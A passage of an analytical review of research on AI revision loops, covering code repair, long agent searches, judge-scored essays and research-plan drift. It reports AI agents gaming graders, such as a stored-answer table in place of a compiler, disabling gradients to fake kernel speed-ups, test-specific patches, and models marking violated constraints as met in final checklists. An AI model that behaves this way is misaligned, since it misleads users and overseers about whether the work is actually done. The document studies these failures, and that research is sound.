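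A better test made more difference. In another experiment, the loop used the official tests that reproduce each bug, and only the official regression tests, which check behaviour that worked before the repair, stayed hidden. Among patches that passed the reproduction tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's failed a regression test. The failing patches fixed the reported bug, as far as the official tests could detect, but broke something else. So even with ideal tests for the bug, a loop also needs to check behaviour that the repair shouldn't change.

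### Results with newer models

Several generations of models have followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The closest recent counterpart to this experiment is *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026). In it, one agent writes a test from the issue without seeing any patch. If the test fails on the buggy code, the system freezes it so the repairing agent cannot weaken it. The repairing agent then has up to five revisions to make its patch pass the test, and the system submits the patch as soon as it passes. The official tests again decide whether the task is solved.

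The table below gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. SWE-bench Pro is another benchmark of repository repairs, and Qwen-3.5-35B is a smaller open model. The last column uses feedback from the official tests for the bug, which would not be available in a real loop.

| Repairing model | Benchmark | First patch | Revised against the same model's test | Revised against official tests |
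|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | SWE-bench Verified | 61.2% | **57.3%** | 69.4% |

GPT-5.6 gained 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, a much larger benefit than Ahmed and colleagues had found. The loop worked as intended in one example from the web framework Django. The first patch checked an argument's type only when the argument was non-empty, so an empty list went unchecked. The generated test caught this, and the revision changed the condition to fix it.

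Qwen solved on average about 20 fewer of the benchmark's 500 tasks after revising against its own tests, so revision must have broken more patches than it fixed. When the same Qwen repairer used tests written by GPT-5.6, its score rose to 65.3%, which suggests that Qwen's tests caused the drop. Only 22.2% of Qwen's tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' repair, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6's.

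The selection formula assumed that correct candidates always pass, but a bad test can also reject a correct patch, and the repairer then changes the patch until it passes. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen to repair code better, which raised its first patches to 68.3%, but revising them against Qwen's original tests lowered the result to 64.6%. When they also trained the agent that writes the tests, the two together reached 72.6%. Anyone running such a loop should therefore measure how often its tests reject correct code before letting it revise patches.

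The tiny gain on SWE-bench Pro may have another cause. A typical task there has three official tests for the bug, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified, and each generated test focuses on a single behaviour. Tao and colleagues think the generated tests left other required behaviour untested, though the two benchmarks differ in other ways.

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much one well-chosen test can add. The study looked at programs that need repair because a new version of Python, Node.js or SQLite behaves differently. Some of these changes cause no error. For instance, Python's sum function now returns a more accurate decimal, which may no longer match the totals stored in a ledger. In the main experiment, a repair was a choice among documented code fragments, so Chen and colleagues could run every possible repair and count how many wrong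 ones passed a check.

A check on typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Chen and colleagues added one unusual input from the release note for the change, which cut this to 6.5%. The check still rejected only about 1% of the correct repairs.

The same input was less effective against the strongest model Chen and colleagues tried. They tested it on whole programs written by models that were wrong but ran without errors on typical inputs. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, the extra input cut the share of these programs accepted from 52% to 11%. For GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, the share fell only from 71% to 48%. GPT-5.6-luna produced few wrong programs, so its figures are less certain, but they fit Iyengar's earlier finding that stronger models' mistakes pass checks more often. None of these programs went through a revision loop, so the result concerns what a check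 misses before any reviser has adapted to it.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did use loops, on much larger jobs. Coding agents used starter code to build 30 systems, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel, and revised them against visible tests that each covered one feature. The held-out tests combined the same features, as the written specification required. Agents using GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models passed nearly all the visible tests. The agent using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones.

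The most extreme case was a C compiler. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It also wrote a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to a stored answer. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search selected the table because of its higher visible score and discarded the compiler, which was incomplete but worked.

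Zhao and colleagues use the whole gap between the two scores as a measure of reward hacking. This measure is too broad, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time, and an unfinished program that exploited nothing would also show a gap. On inspection, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built the features separately, and they failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping results could not find columns that came from joining two tables.

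Adding visible tests for combinations of features cut the average gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points.

### What faulty repairs look like

Stored answers are easy to spot once someone reads the code. Most faulty repairs look more ordinary. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, inspected 812 repairs of Java bugs by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and compared each with the developer's own fix. They judged 72.7% faulty. Each repair was a single attempt by a model that could not run any tests, so the rate says nothing about loops. Their counts do show what kinds of mistake a reviewer should expect:

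| Fault | Share of faulty repairs |
|---|---|
| Changed code that did not cause the bug | 45.9% |
| Right place, wrong approach | 18.5% |
| Did not compile | 15.3% |
| Fixed only part of the bug | 8.8% |
| Wrong condition or limit | 3.4% |
| Misused an existing function | 2.5% |
| Added an unnecessary condition or special case | 2.4% |
| Added a special case that suits the failing test | 2.0% |
| Other | 1.2% |

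In a charting library, copying an empty data series caused a crash. The developer replaced the copying method, while Claude kept the old method and added a special case for empty series, which was enough to pass every test. An unnecessary addition can be harder to notice. In one repair to the Closure compiler, the developer made the program ignore one more kind of expression, and GPT-5 made it ignore that kind and another one. In another Closure repair, the developer widened a condition that guarded a step, and Claude deleted the condition, much as GenProg had deleted checks in C programs a decade earlier.

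About one in six faulty repairs passed all the developers' tests. Of those that passed, only about one in eight was a special case that suited the failing test. The rest included changes in the wrong place, partial fixes and wrong conditions, which can look like reasonable code. A reviewer who looks only for tricks aimed at the tests would therefore miss most of the faulty repairs that pass. To catch the others, the reviewer would need to compare the code with what the program should do, or use further checks such as the automatic detectors that *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026) examines.

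## Deciding how many rounds to run

Each extra round can fix faults or introduce new ones. The repair experiments mostly compared the first patch with the final one, after at most 15 rounds. Choosing a number of rounds also requires knowing what happens between those two patches and in much longer runs.

### From 10 steps to 100

Zhao and colleagues measured this in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), an earlier version of their SpecBench work. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 revised programs for 100 steps. At each step the agent proposed edits, ran a visible evaluation and chose which version to build on.

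In 43 of the tasks, the agent had to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that runs one operation of a neural network on a graphics processor. The visible grade was the kernel's speed in isolation. For the held-out score, the researchers used the kernel in training a complete model and measured the training speed. Another ten tasks were contest problems on topics such as scheduling and packing. The agent saw its score on some of the test cases, and the held-out score covered all of them.

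A run counted as reward hacking if the program improved on the visible measure but not on the held-out one. This happened in 73.8% of kernel runs and 46.8% of algorithm runs. One such exploit is to disable gradients, the quantities a network needs in order to learn, which makes the kernel faster but useless for training. But the count may include legitimate improvements. A kernel can take up so little of the training time that speeding it up makes no measurable difference, and the run then counts as hacking.

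For kernels, the measure of this problem rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The abstract calls it the percentage of reward hacking, while the body describes it as the share of tasks with a visible gain minus the share with a held-out gain. The body's description fits better, since the hacking rate over all the 100-step runs was 73.8%.

Zhao and colleagues think that the early steps find most of the legitimate gains and that later steps increasingly select exploits. The rise is consistent with this, but it does not show that later steps destroyed earlier gains. At step 10, many tasks may not have gained on either the visible or the held-out measure. The figure goes up whenever one of these tasks later gains only on the visible measure, even if its held-out score stays the same.

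They also tested a remedy they call retrospection. The agent sees the history of its search, including the code changes and scores, and judges whether it has been exploiting the benchmark. If it concludes that it has, later prompts include a warning. The grade stays the same. The table gives the share of runs across all three models that counted as reward hacking.

| When the agent looks back | Kernels | Algorithms |
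|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a step, with probability 0.1 | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a step, with probability 0.15 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a step, with probability 0.2 | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| Whenever the visible score reaches a new best | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Looking back with probability 0.15 helped, but 0.1 and 0.2 did not. This is hard to explain, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Looking back at each new best score makes more sense, because that is when an exploit would have raised the score. It gave the lowest rate for kernels but the highest for algorithms. There were only ten algorithm problems, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect.

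### Larger programs and longer searches

Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and held-out test scores on SpecBench was larger for larger programs. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, because a program passed every visible test and no held-out one.

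The abstract reports the growth as 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body reports 27 and specifies that this is the growth at the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Both figures measure growth with code size, not with the number of rounds in a loop. Size explains little of the variation (R² = 0.21), and it is correlated with other differences between tasks, such as language, since most of the small tasks are in Python and nearly all the largest are in C.

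The typical gap never closed as the search went on, and it widened in later steps for the agents Codex and Claude Code. The gap at the 90th percentile stayed large throughout and often grew.

The gap between visible and held-out test scores was also wider for weaker models, as ranked by a general-knowledge test. They passed almost as many visible tests as stronger models but far fewer held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that weaker models hack more. It is explained equally well by weaker models being less able to write programs that pass the held-out tests, and inability could also explain the effect of program size. Zhao and colleagues reply that the specification requires every combination they test, so a program that meets it would pass both suites. This shows that the failures are real, but not that pursuing the visible grade caused them.

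One of SpecBench's case studies shows that a gap between visible and held-out scores can appear even when code was never revised against the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite. The compiler had never been through a SpecBench loop, yet it passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It compiled more than 97% of the valid programs that combined features. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. The suite used in development contained only valid programs, so the requirement to reject invalid ones was never graded during development.

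A growing gap can even accompany progress. A program that does not work at all fails both suites and has a gap of zero. Consider an invented run:

| Round | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 4 |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| 3 | 85% | 70% | 15 |
| 4 | 96% | 64% | 32 |
| 5 | 93% | 58% | 35 |

The gap widens in every round, but the program gets better until round 3, so stopping the loop when the gap begins to widen would be too early. The reason to stop after round 3 is that the held-out score then falls.

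### Repeated requests to improve

Many people revise without tests, by repeatedly asking a model to make something better. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, studied how this affects security. They began with ten C and Java programs in which analysis tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o rewrote each program ten times in a row, with no human review between rounds. In separate chains, the researchers asked it for speed, new features, better security, or just improvement.

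Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7, and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Requests for features produced 158 distinct vulnerabilities, requests for speed 124, vague requests 67, and requests for security 38. The paper's headline figure, a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, is hard to interpret because the original programs had none.

The type of fault depended on the request. Memory errors made up 42.7% of the vulnerabilities in the chains that asked for speed. In one of these chains, the first rewrite sped up a memory function by removing a bounds check, an example of the trade-off mechanism. A new feature can introduce a fault without breaking existing code, so a vulnerability in the chains that asked for features doesn't always indicate a violating revision. Even when the request was for security, only 27% of rounds made the code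 safer on balance, and most of those were among the first three.

Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three rounds in a row without human review. Adjacent rounds did not differ significantly and vulnerabilities appeared from the start, so their data give no specific reason to stop at three. The limit is better read as a rule of thumb, based on ten programs and a model that is now old.

Specific requests can do better than vague ones, depending on the task. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran 12-turn conversations with four models on 50 problems each in coding, mathematics and scientific ideas. Some prompts just asked the model to improve its answer, while others asked for a specific improvement, such as faster code, a more novel idea or a more detailed proof.

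For code, the stronger models did best on the first turn. Claude Sonnet 4 started with a 90% pass rate in the chain that asked for speed, and pass rates like this often fell to nearly zero by turn 4. Under vague prompts, its code grew to more than 40 times its original length. Requests for novelty made ideas more original in the early turns but less feasible later.

In mathematics, late turns helped. Averaged over the prompts, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.9% to 40.5%, and it reached 82% when the prompt asked the model to elaborate on each step. That is surprisingly high for such a small model on olympiad-level problems. Another language model graded the answers against the reference solutions, and it may have been lenient towards long explanations.

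The experiment's design probably explains part of the collapse in code. From turn 2 onwards, the model saw its previous answer and the request to improve it, but not the original problem. It could drop something the tests needed, such as a required variable name, and have no way to check. Repeating the task in every prompt avoids this risk.

Extra rounds can also take the output further from the original material. *Diagnose, Then Refine* (2026) describes a speech system that corrects its own recordings. Over three rounds on neutral speech, the rate of wrong words stayed flat, at 1.86%, 1.85% and 1.85%, while the voice's similarity to the intended speaker fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and then to 0.60. The later rounds worked from audio the system had already altered, not from the original. The paper recommends stopping after one or two rounds.

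Laban and colleagues had models edit documents and then reverse the edits, and their experiment shows how such damage builds up over longer chains. When they extended some chains from 20 edits to 100, the loss slowed but did not stop, and GPT 5.4's documents ended below 60% similarity to the original.

Repeated editing damaged longer documents more. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 had preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), but only 59.9% of those of about 10,000. Short trials were a poor guide to later results. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but after 20 they scored 48.3% and 64.1%.

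About 80% of the total loss came from sudden drops of at least 10 points in one pair of edits, which Laban and colleagues call critical failures. With GPT 5.4, 13.9% of documents had at least one critical failure after the first pair, and 55.2% did by the end of 20 edits. So a limit on rounds only reduces the number of chances for a critical failure. Comparing each version with the one before could catch the failure when it happens, if someone can tell a large loss from a large change the user asked for.

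### When another round is worth its cost

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat the number of rounds as an economic decision. Let *x* be the best score so far, between 0 and 1, let β be the value of a perfect score, and let *c* be the cost of a round. The loop keeps its best version, so *x* never falls. They also assume that the expected gain from a round shrinks as *x* rises. If the next round is not worth its cost now, no later round will be either, because the score can only stay the same or go up. The best rule therefore looks just one round ahead:

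```
stop when  β · E[ x(next) - x ]  ≤  c
```

Here E stands for the expected value. The rule is equivalent to using the same pass mark in every round. Hammar and colleagues used 50 programming tasks to estimate the gains and 50 others to test the rule, with three inexpensive models. Most of the improvement in speed and memory use came in the first three or four rounds. The rule gave better value than running any fixed number of rounds from one to six.

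However, the rule counts every rise in the grade as a benefit, even when it comes from a violating revision. The cost of a round should also include the harm it is likely to do. Suppose successive rounds bring gains worth €8, €4, €2, €1, €0.50 and so on, and each round costs €0.30. The rule then allows five rounds. If each round also has a 3% chance of breaking an untested requirement, and the break would cost €50 to fix, the expected harm is €1.50 per round. Each round then costs €1.80 in total, so the loop should stop after three.

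The rule also ignores how many attempts have already failed, since it predicts the same gain from the next round whenever the score is unchanged. In practice, a model can get stuck. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reports that repair attempts quickly lose their effect, and tests an alternative in which the system clears the conversation and starts again from the problem statement, within the same limit of six attempts. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that a model revising its own answers gained almost nothing after the first pass, and recommends using the computation for independent answers or outside checks instead. As the selection formula showed, independent attempts still need a check that rejects wrong results.

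A simpler rule is to stop once the changes stay small for several rounds in a row. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) suggests this rule, having found that most edits to abstracts came in the first few rounds. It avoids wasted work, but a stable text can still be wrong. For example, the bank function would have stayed the same in later rounds once the tool had deleted the overdraft check.

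### Which version to keep

A loop can return an earlier version instead of its last one. In the invented run above, the last version passes 58% of the held-out tests, the version from round 4, which has the best visible score, passes 64%, and the version from round 3 passes 70%. Returning the version with the best visible score protects the graded qualities from a bad final round, but it doesn't protect the rest of the task.

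SpecBench allows a rough comparison of the first two choices through three search strategies, none of which was reliably safer. Linear revises a single chain and returns the last version. Autoresearch also follows one chain but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE explores several branches and builds on the highest-scoring version. Claude Code's gap was about the same under all three. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch and its best held-out score with AIDE. OpenCode, which ran other companies' models, had its largest gap with AIDE.

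Hidden evaluation made a clearer difference in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), where agents built prediction models for past competitions on the website Kaggle. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, they ranked on average at the 56.8th percentile of the competition leaderboards after 24 hours and at the 56.3rd after 72, so two more days of search did not improve their rank. When a separate program scored every version on the same data, with the answers hidden from the agents, their average rank was the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72.

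Earlier researchers had blamed such stagnation on overfitting. To test this, Hambardzumyan and colleagues set aside two hidden portions of the data, one to guide the search and one to choose the final version. If the search had overfitted the first portion, the versions chosen using it should have become worse over time. Instead they kept improving, and were almost as good as those chosen using the second portion. The researchers concluded that noise had caused the earlier stagnation. When agents pick their own validation data, some versions score well by luck, and a longer search finds more of them. In such a loop, fixing the scorer helps more than cutting the number of rounds.

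This remedy works when the grade measures the right thing unreliably, but it does not add a missing requirement. For example, more hidden examples of customers withdrawing no more than their balance would never have exposed the missing overdraft check.

Selecting on hidden results can reduce reward hacking over time. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite the code of another for eight days. The system kept a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions scored better on data that the new agent could not see. On separate kernel tasks, scored much as in the 100-step study, the reward hacking rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the original agent to 32% (12 of 38) for the last one kept. The researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible, though one had added a standing reminder that hidden data would decide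 the score. So further optimisation does not have to widen the gap, at least when the selection uses results that the agent cannot optimise directly.

For an ordinary revision loop, this suggests saving every version and running held-out checks on each. The loop should stop when a check that used to pass begins to fail, or when the expected gain no longer justifies another round. It should then return the best version from before any failure. An overall held-out score can hide a broken requirement, as with the Java patches, and it is noisy when there are few checks. SpecBench's database task, for example, has only 11 held-out tests, so each one changes the score by about 9 points.

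Using held-out checks to decide when to stop or which version to keep makes them part of the grade. The loop can then select versions that pass by luck, even if the model never sees the checks. An unbiased estimate of the final version's quality requires a separate set of checks that wasn't used for either decision.

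## Revising text on feedback from a user or a judge model

An essay or a research plan has no test suite, so in a revision loop a judge model or the user who asked for the changes usually has to read and grade it. Damage from a revision is easier to miss than in code, because nothing crashes when a revised plan goes over its budget.

### Essays and posts rewritten for a score

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge model's scores with people's. The researchers started with 23 personal essays from college applications. One model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes as the judge, then rewrote the essay as the author. They ran five rounds with GPT-3.5 in both roles, then repeated the process with GPT-4. Both roles had the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style.

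The researchers then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score every draft on the same rubric. Three people scored each draft, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose far above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The two agreed strongly only on grammar and punctuation. On the other qualities, the raters saw either no improvement or a decline after the first round. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores were rising by the later rounds, so the two moved in the same direction.

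When the same model scored each draft without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so language models' tendency to favor their own writing does not explain the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could each see. The gap was clear when both saw one round and wider when both saw three. When one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. With only 23 essays in each setting, though, a real gap could easily fail to reach significance.

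Grading each draft in a fresh conversation, without the earlier versions and criticism, would take little effort. However, Pan and colleagues never used their fresh judge to guide the revisions. If the author had revised to raise that judge's scores, those scores might also have diverged from the human ones.

In the essay experiment, the judge mismeasured qualities on its rubric. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, another 2024 paper, by Pan, Jones and colleagues, studies a harm that the grade left out. In their example, an agent whose job is to increase engagement on Twitter looks up its earlier posts and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. They call this in-context reward hacking because the optimisation happens while the model is in use, not during training. Tests on a fixed set of prompts miss it, since the harm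 appears only when the model's output affects what it reads next.

People have since built similar loops for professional documents. *Review Arcade* describes one that edits scientific papers to raise a model reviewer's score. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a judge model guided revisions of patent drafts for nine inventions. With the model on its fastest setting, the judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 over four rounds. A plain request to revise, without the judge's report, raised it to 6.33, so the feedback accounted for less than a third of the gain. The paper warns that a higher judge score may not mean a better patent by professional standards.

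### Feedback from a judge that cannot see the requirements

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured what happens when the judge lacks information about the task. It used IFEval, a set of writing requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a keyword. A model revised 1,080 responses once each, under different kinds of feedback, and the program checked all 1,664 requirements before and after.

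| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Original responses) | 84% |
| Report from a judge that saw only the response | **70%** |
| None, just a request to revise | 87% |
| Report from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| The program's exact list of failures | 90% |

The model could read the instruction in every case. When it revised without a report, it fixed 98 requirements and broke 56. With the report from the judge that saw only the response, it fixed 90 and broke 331. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331 and had not mentioned the other 146, which the model broke while editing something else. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the loop on 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then to 71%, then to 68%.

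Judges that see the user's request but not the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions to the model, are more common than judges that cannot see the request at all. Kumar and colleagues imitated the first kind by removing every requirement about format, length, keywords and the like from the request before the judge read it. When the model revised the 300 responses using this judge's feedback, it broke 66 requirements and fixed 28. These counts don't show how many revisions both broke a requirement and raised the judge's grade, but they do show that feedback from a judge that sees only part of the task can be worse than no feedback.

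A plain request to revise can also introduce errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it led the model to change 69 of 265 correct solutions to incorrect ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this happens because a finished calculation gives the model nothing new to consult, whereas a writer can reread the instruction and check a word limit.

### Research plans under pressure to improve

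In many conversations the only feedback is the user's next request. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) introduced DriftBench, a benchmark that tests whether a plan still meets its original requirements after several such requests. It has 38 research briefs from 24 fields, each with an objective, five to eight hard constraints and a few banned moves. One brief calls for a study of whether vaccine hesitancy predicts measles outbreaks in US counties, and excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents.

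Seven models wrote proposals under four conditions:

- **Single-shot:** the model writes one proposal.
- **Neutral:** the conversation has six turns, and the user says only "Continue" between the first proposal and the final one.
- **Pressure:** the user asks for more novelty, a clearer mechanism, one more component and a tighter causal story, then for a final proposal.
- **Checkpointed:** the user applies the same pressure, but prompts after turns 2 and 4 take the model back to the brief.

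Each model handled each brief twice per condition, which gave 2,116 usable runs. A judge model scored the final proposal's adherence to the constraints from 0 to 4. A 4 means the proposal fully respects every constraint, a 3 means it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and a 2 means it clearly violates one. More violations lower the score further. The judge also scored unnecessary complexity from 0 to 4, where 0 is best.

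After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to repeat the objective, constraints and banned moves word for word. Kruthof never added the answers to the main conversation. This check shows whether the model can reproduce a constraint when its proposal departs from it. It doesn't test memory, because the brief is still in the model's context.

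From this, Kruthof calculates a "knows-but-violates" rate, which is the share of pressured runs that score below 4 on adherence even though the model's last restatement was at least 80% accurate. The name overstates what the rate measures, because stretching one constraint is enough to count as a violation.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged all the single-shot and pressured runs. Under pressure, average adherence fell from 3.77 to 3.45 according to Opus and from 3.24 to 2.90 according to GPT-5.4. Complexity rose from 0.16 to 1.65 and from 1.05 to 2.63. The two judges therefore agreed on the size of the fall in adherence, although GPT-5.4 was about half a point stricter throughout. They gave very different knows-but-violates rates:

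| Model | Change in adherence under pressure (Opus) | Knows-but-violates rate (Opus) | Knows-but-violates rate (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.01 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.05 | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.17 | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.30 | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.64 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.37 | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.70 | 93.4% | 96.1% |

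Most pressured runs score 3 or 4, and the rate counts every run that scores below 4, so a slightly stricter judge would lower many 4s to 3s and so raise it. The average change in adherence is more reliable than the rate.

The knows-but-violates rate also includes constraints that the first draft had already missed. When GPT-5.4 judged its own proposals, 42.1% of the pressured runs counted as knows-but-violates, yet its average adherence was 3.58 both with and without pressure. In a small follow-up with coding briefs, Flash-Lite fell short of full adherence in 19 of 20 single-shot runs and 16 of 20 pressured runs.

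In another example, on the measles brief, Flash-Lite's first proposal set the population limit at 1,000 residents instead of 10,000. It never corrected the error, and it marked the constraint as met in its final checklist even though it had just restated the brief correctly. The run counts towards the rate, but no revision broke the constraint.

Turn-by-turn scores give better evidence that revision does damage. Opus scored the first five turns for two models, with 38 runs in each condition. Under pressure, the share of Flash-Lite's proposals scoring below 4 rose from 42.1% at turn 1 to 78.9% at turn 2, when the user asked for something more novel and publishable, and reached 86.8% by turn 5. No such jump occurred when the user said only "Continue". GPT-5.4's adherence barely changed, even though its proposals became more complex.

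Most of this damage was mild, at least according to Opus, which gave a 3 to 91% of the runs that counted as knows-but-violates. GPT-5.4 put about a third of the runs it counted below 3. Human raters were harsher than Opus in one respect. Four people, including Kruthof, labelled the constraints in 109 proposals and found outright violations in the following shares:

| Condition | Proposals with a violation |
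|---|---|
| Single-shot | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Neutral | 3 of 14 (21.4%) |
| Pressure | 15 of 41 (36.6%) |
| Checkpointed | 10 of 28 (35.7%) |

Human raters and a judge model that assessed each constraint separately both checked 486 constraints. The raters marked 27 as violated, and the judge marked none. The judge also read the writing model's closing checklist, which Kruthof had hidden from the raters, so the checklist's claims of compliance may have influenced it. The raters also disagreed a good deal among themselves. One found 15 violations in a set of 55 proposals, and another found 86 in the other set.

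The judges' scores separate the effect of pressure from that of extra turns: 33% of single-shot runs, 31% of neutral runs and 53% of pressured runs scored below 4. The human sample has too few neutral proposals to separate the two effects.

Returning to the brief at checkpoints lowered the knows-but-violates rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen and from 98.7% to 86.8% for Sonnet. A length limit had cut off many of Sonnet's final proposals, and among the complete ones the rate fell from 100% to 55%. The rate hardly changed for Llama, Flash-Lite and Gemini Pro. Kruthof also had a second model warn the first, naming each constraint it had violated. These warnings clearly lowered the rate only for Flash-Lite, from 76.3% to 50.0%.

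### Whether a later request overrides the brief

A user who writes "add one more component" may be changing the task. If so, a proposal that exceeds the original budget to include it follows the new instructions, and DriftBench is wrong to count it as a failure. Kruthof accepts that part of the effect may come from models adapting to the latest turn.

The objection has some support in how developers want models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models, summarises how those rules rank instructions. A developer's instructions outrank a user's. Between instructions of equal rank, explicit ones outrank implicit ones, and if that doesn't settle it, later ones outrank earlier ones.

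In DriftBench, however, these rules mostly favor keeping to the original brief. The system prompt, which would normally count as the developer's instructions, tells the model to refuse any refinement that would violate a hard constraint and to say so, and a user's later request does not cancel that. The constraints are also explicit, while a request for one more component at most implies that the user would accept a bigger budget. In the last request, the user asks for a checklist of the constraints, which would make little sense if the user had dropped them.

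The models' answers don't suggest that they treated the task as changed. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which a commercial model's final proposal stretched or violated a constraint. The model openly renegotiated the constraint in only two of them. In 229 cases, the model included the constraint in its final checklist. It marked the constraint as met in 223 of these and as unmet in none.

Kruthof also argues that if following the latest request fully explained the results, all models would comply equally, but their rates vary widely on identical prompts. This is weaker evidence, since models could differ in how they weigh an old instruction against a new one. GPT-5.4's results are more useful because it added complexity when asked and kept its adherence almost unchanged, so the requests and the constraints were usually compatible.

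The objection is stronger against the rise in complexity. A user who asks for another component is asking for a more complex proposal, so part of the increase comes from doing what the user asked. The objection also has some merit for budgets and other resource limits, which an extra component can easily exceed. Under pressure, the proposals stretched or violated 26% of these limits but only 4% of the prohibitions. However, the benchmark has only seven resource limits, and Kruthof found no significant difference in the effect of pressure across types of constraint.

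It is easier to tell whether a revision broke the original task when the feedback clearly leaves the content alone. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had five research agents revise their reports on feedback from a simulated user. These agents search the web and write long reports with citations. For each question, an expert had listed the points that a good report should cover. A judge model checked the report against this list before and after each revision, and a point counted as broken if its coverage got worse.

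Some feedback concerned only the format, such as a request for bullet points or better section headings. The agents carried out most of these requests, but on average they also broke 21% of the points they had covered before. The average was 31% when the user asked for missing content, and about 13% when the user only asked the agent to reflect on the report and revise it.

A request for bullet points does not cancel the report's other requirements, so a change of task cannot explain these losses. Scoring errors may explain some of them, since the judge had to distinguish full from partial coverage and any drop counted as a loss. If we treat the user's request as the grade, a revision that adds the bullet points but drops a required point raises the grade while breaking the original task.

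Over several rounds, the agents also undid changes that the user had asked for. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, for example, met 90% of the requests at turn 2. By turn 4, it satisfied only 66% of all the requests so far, although the earlier feedback was still in the conversation. Chen and colleagues had designed the requests to build on one another, so later requests gave no reason to undo earlier changes.

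A user can prevent the ambiguity by saying whether a new request replaces the old ones. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, some prompts tell the model to follow a new constraint in addition to the earlier ones, and others tell it to forget the earlier ones. Models can also keep obeying an instruction after the user has withdrawn it, a problem that *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) examines. A test of whether revisions preserve the task should therefore include both requests that add constraints and requests that replace them, because a model that never drops a constraint would do well on a test that only adds them.

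### Drift that levels off

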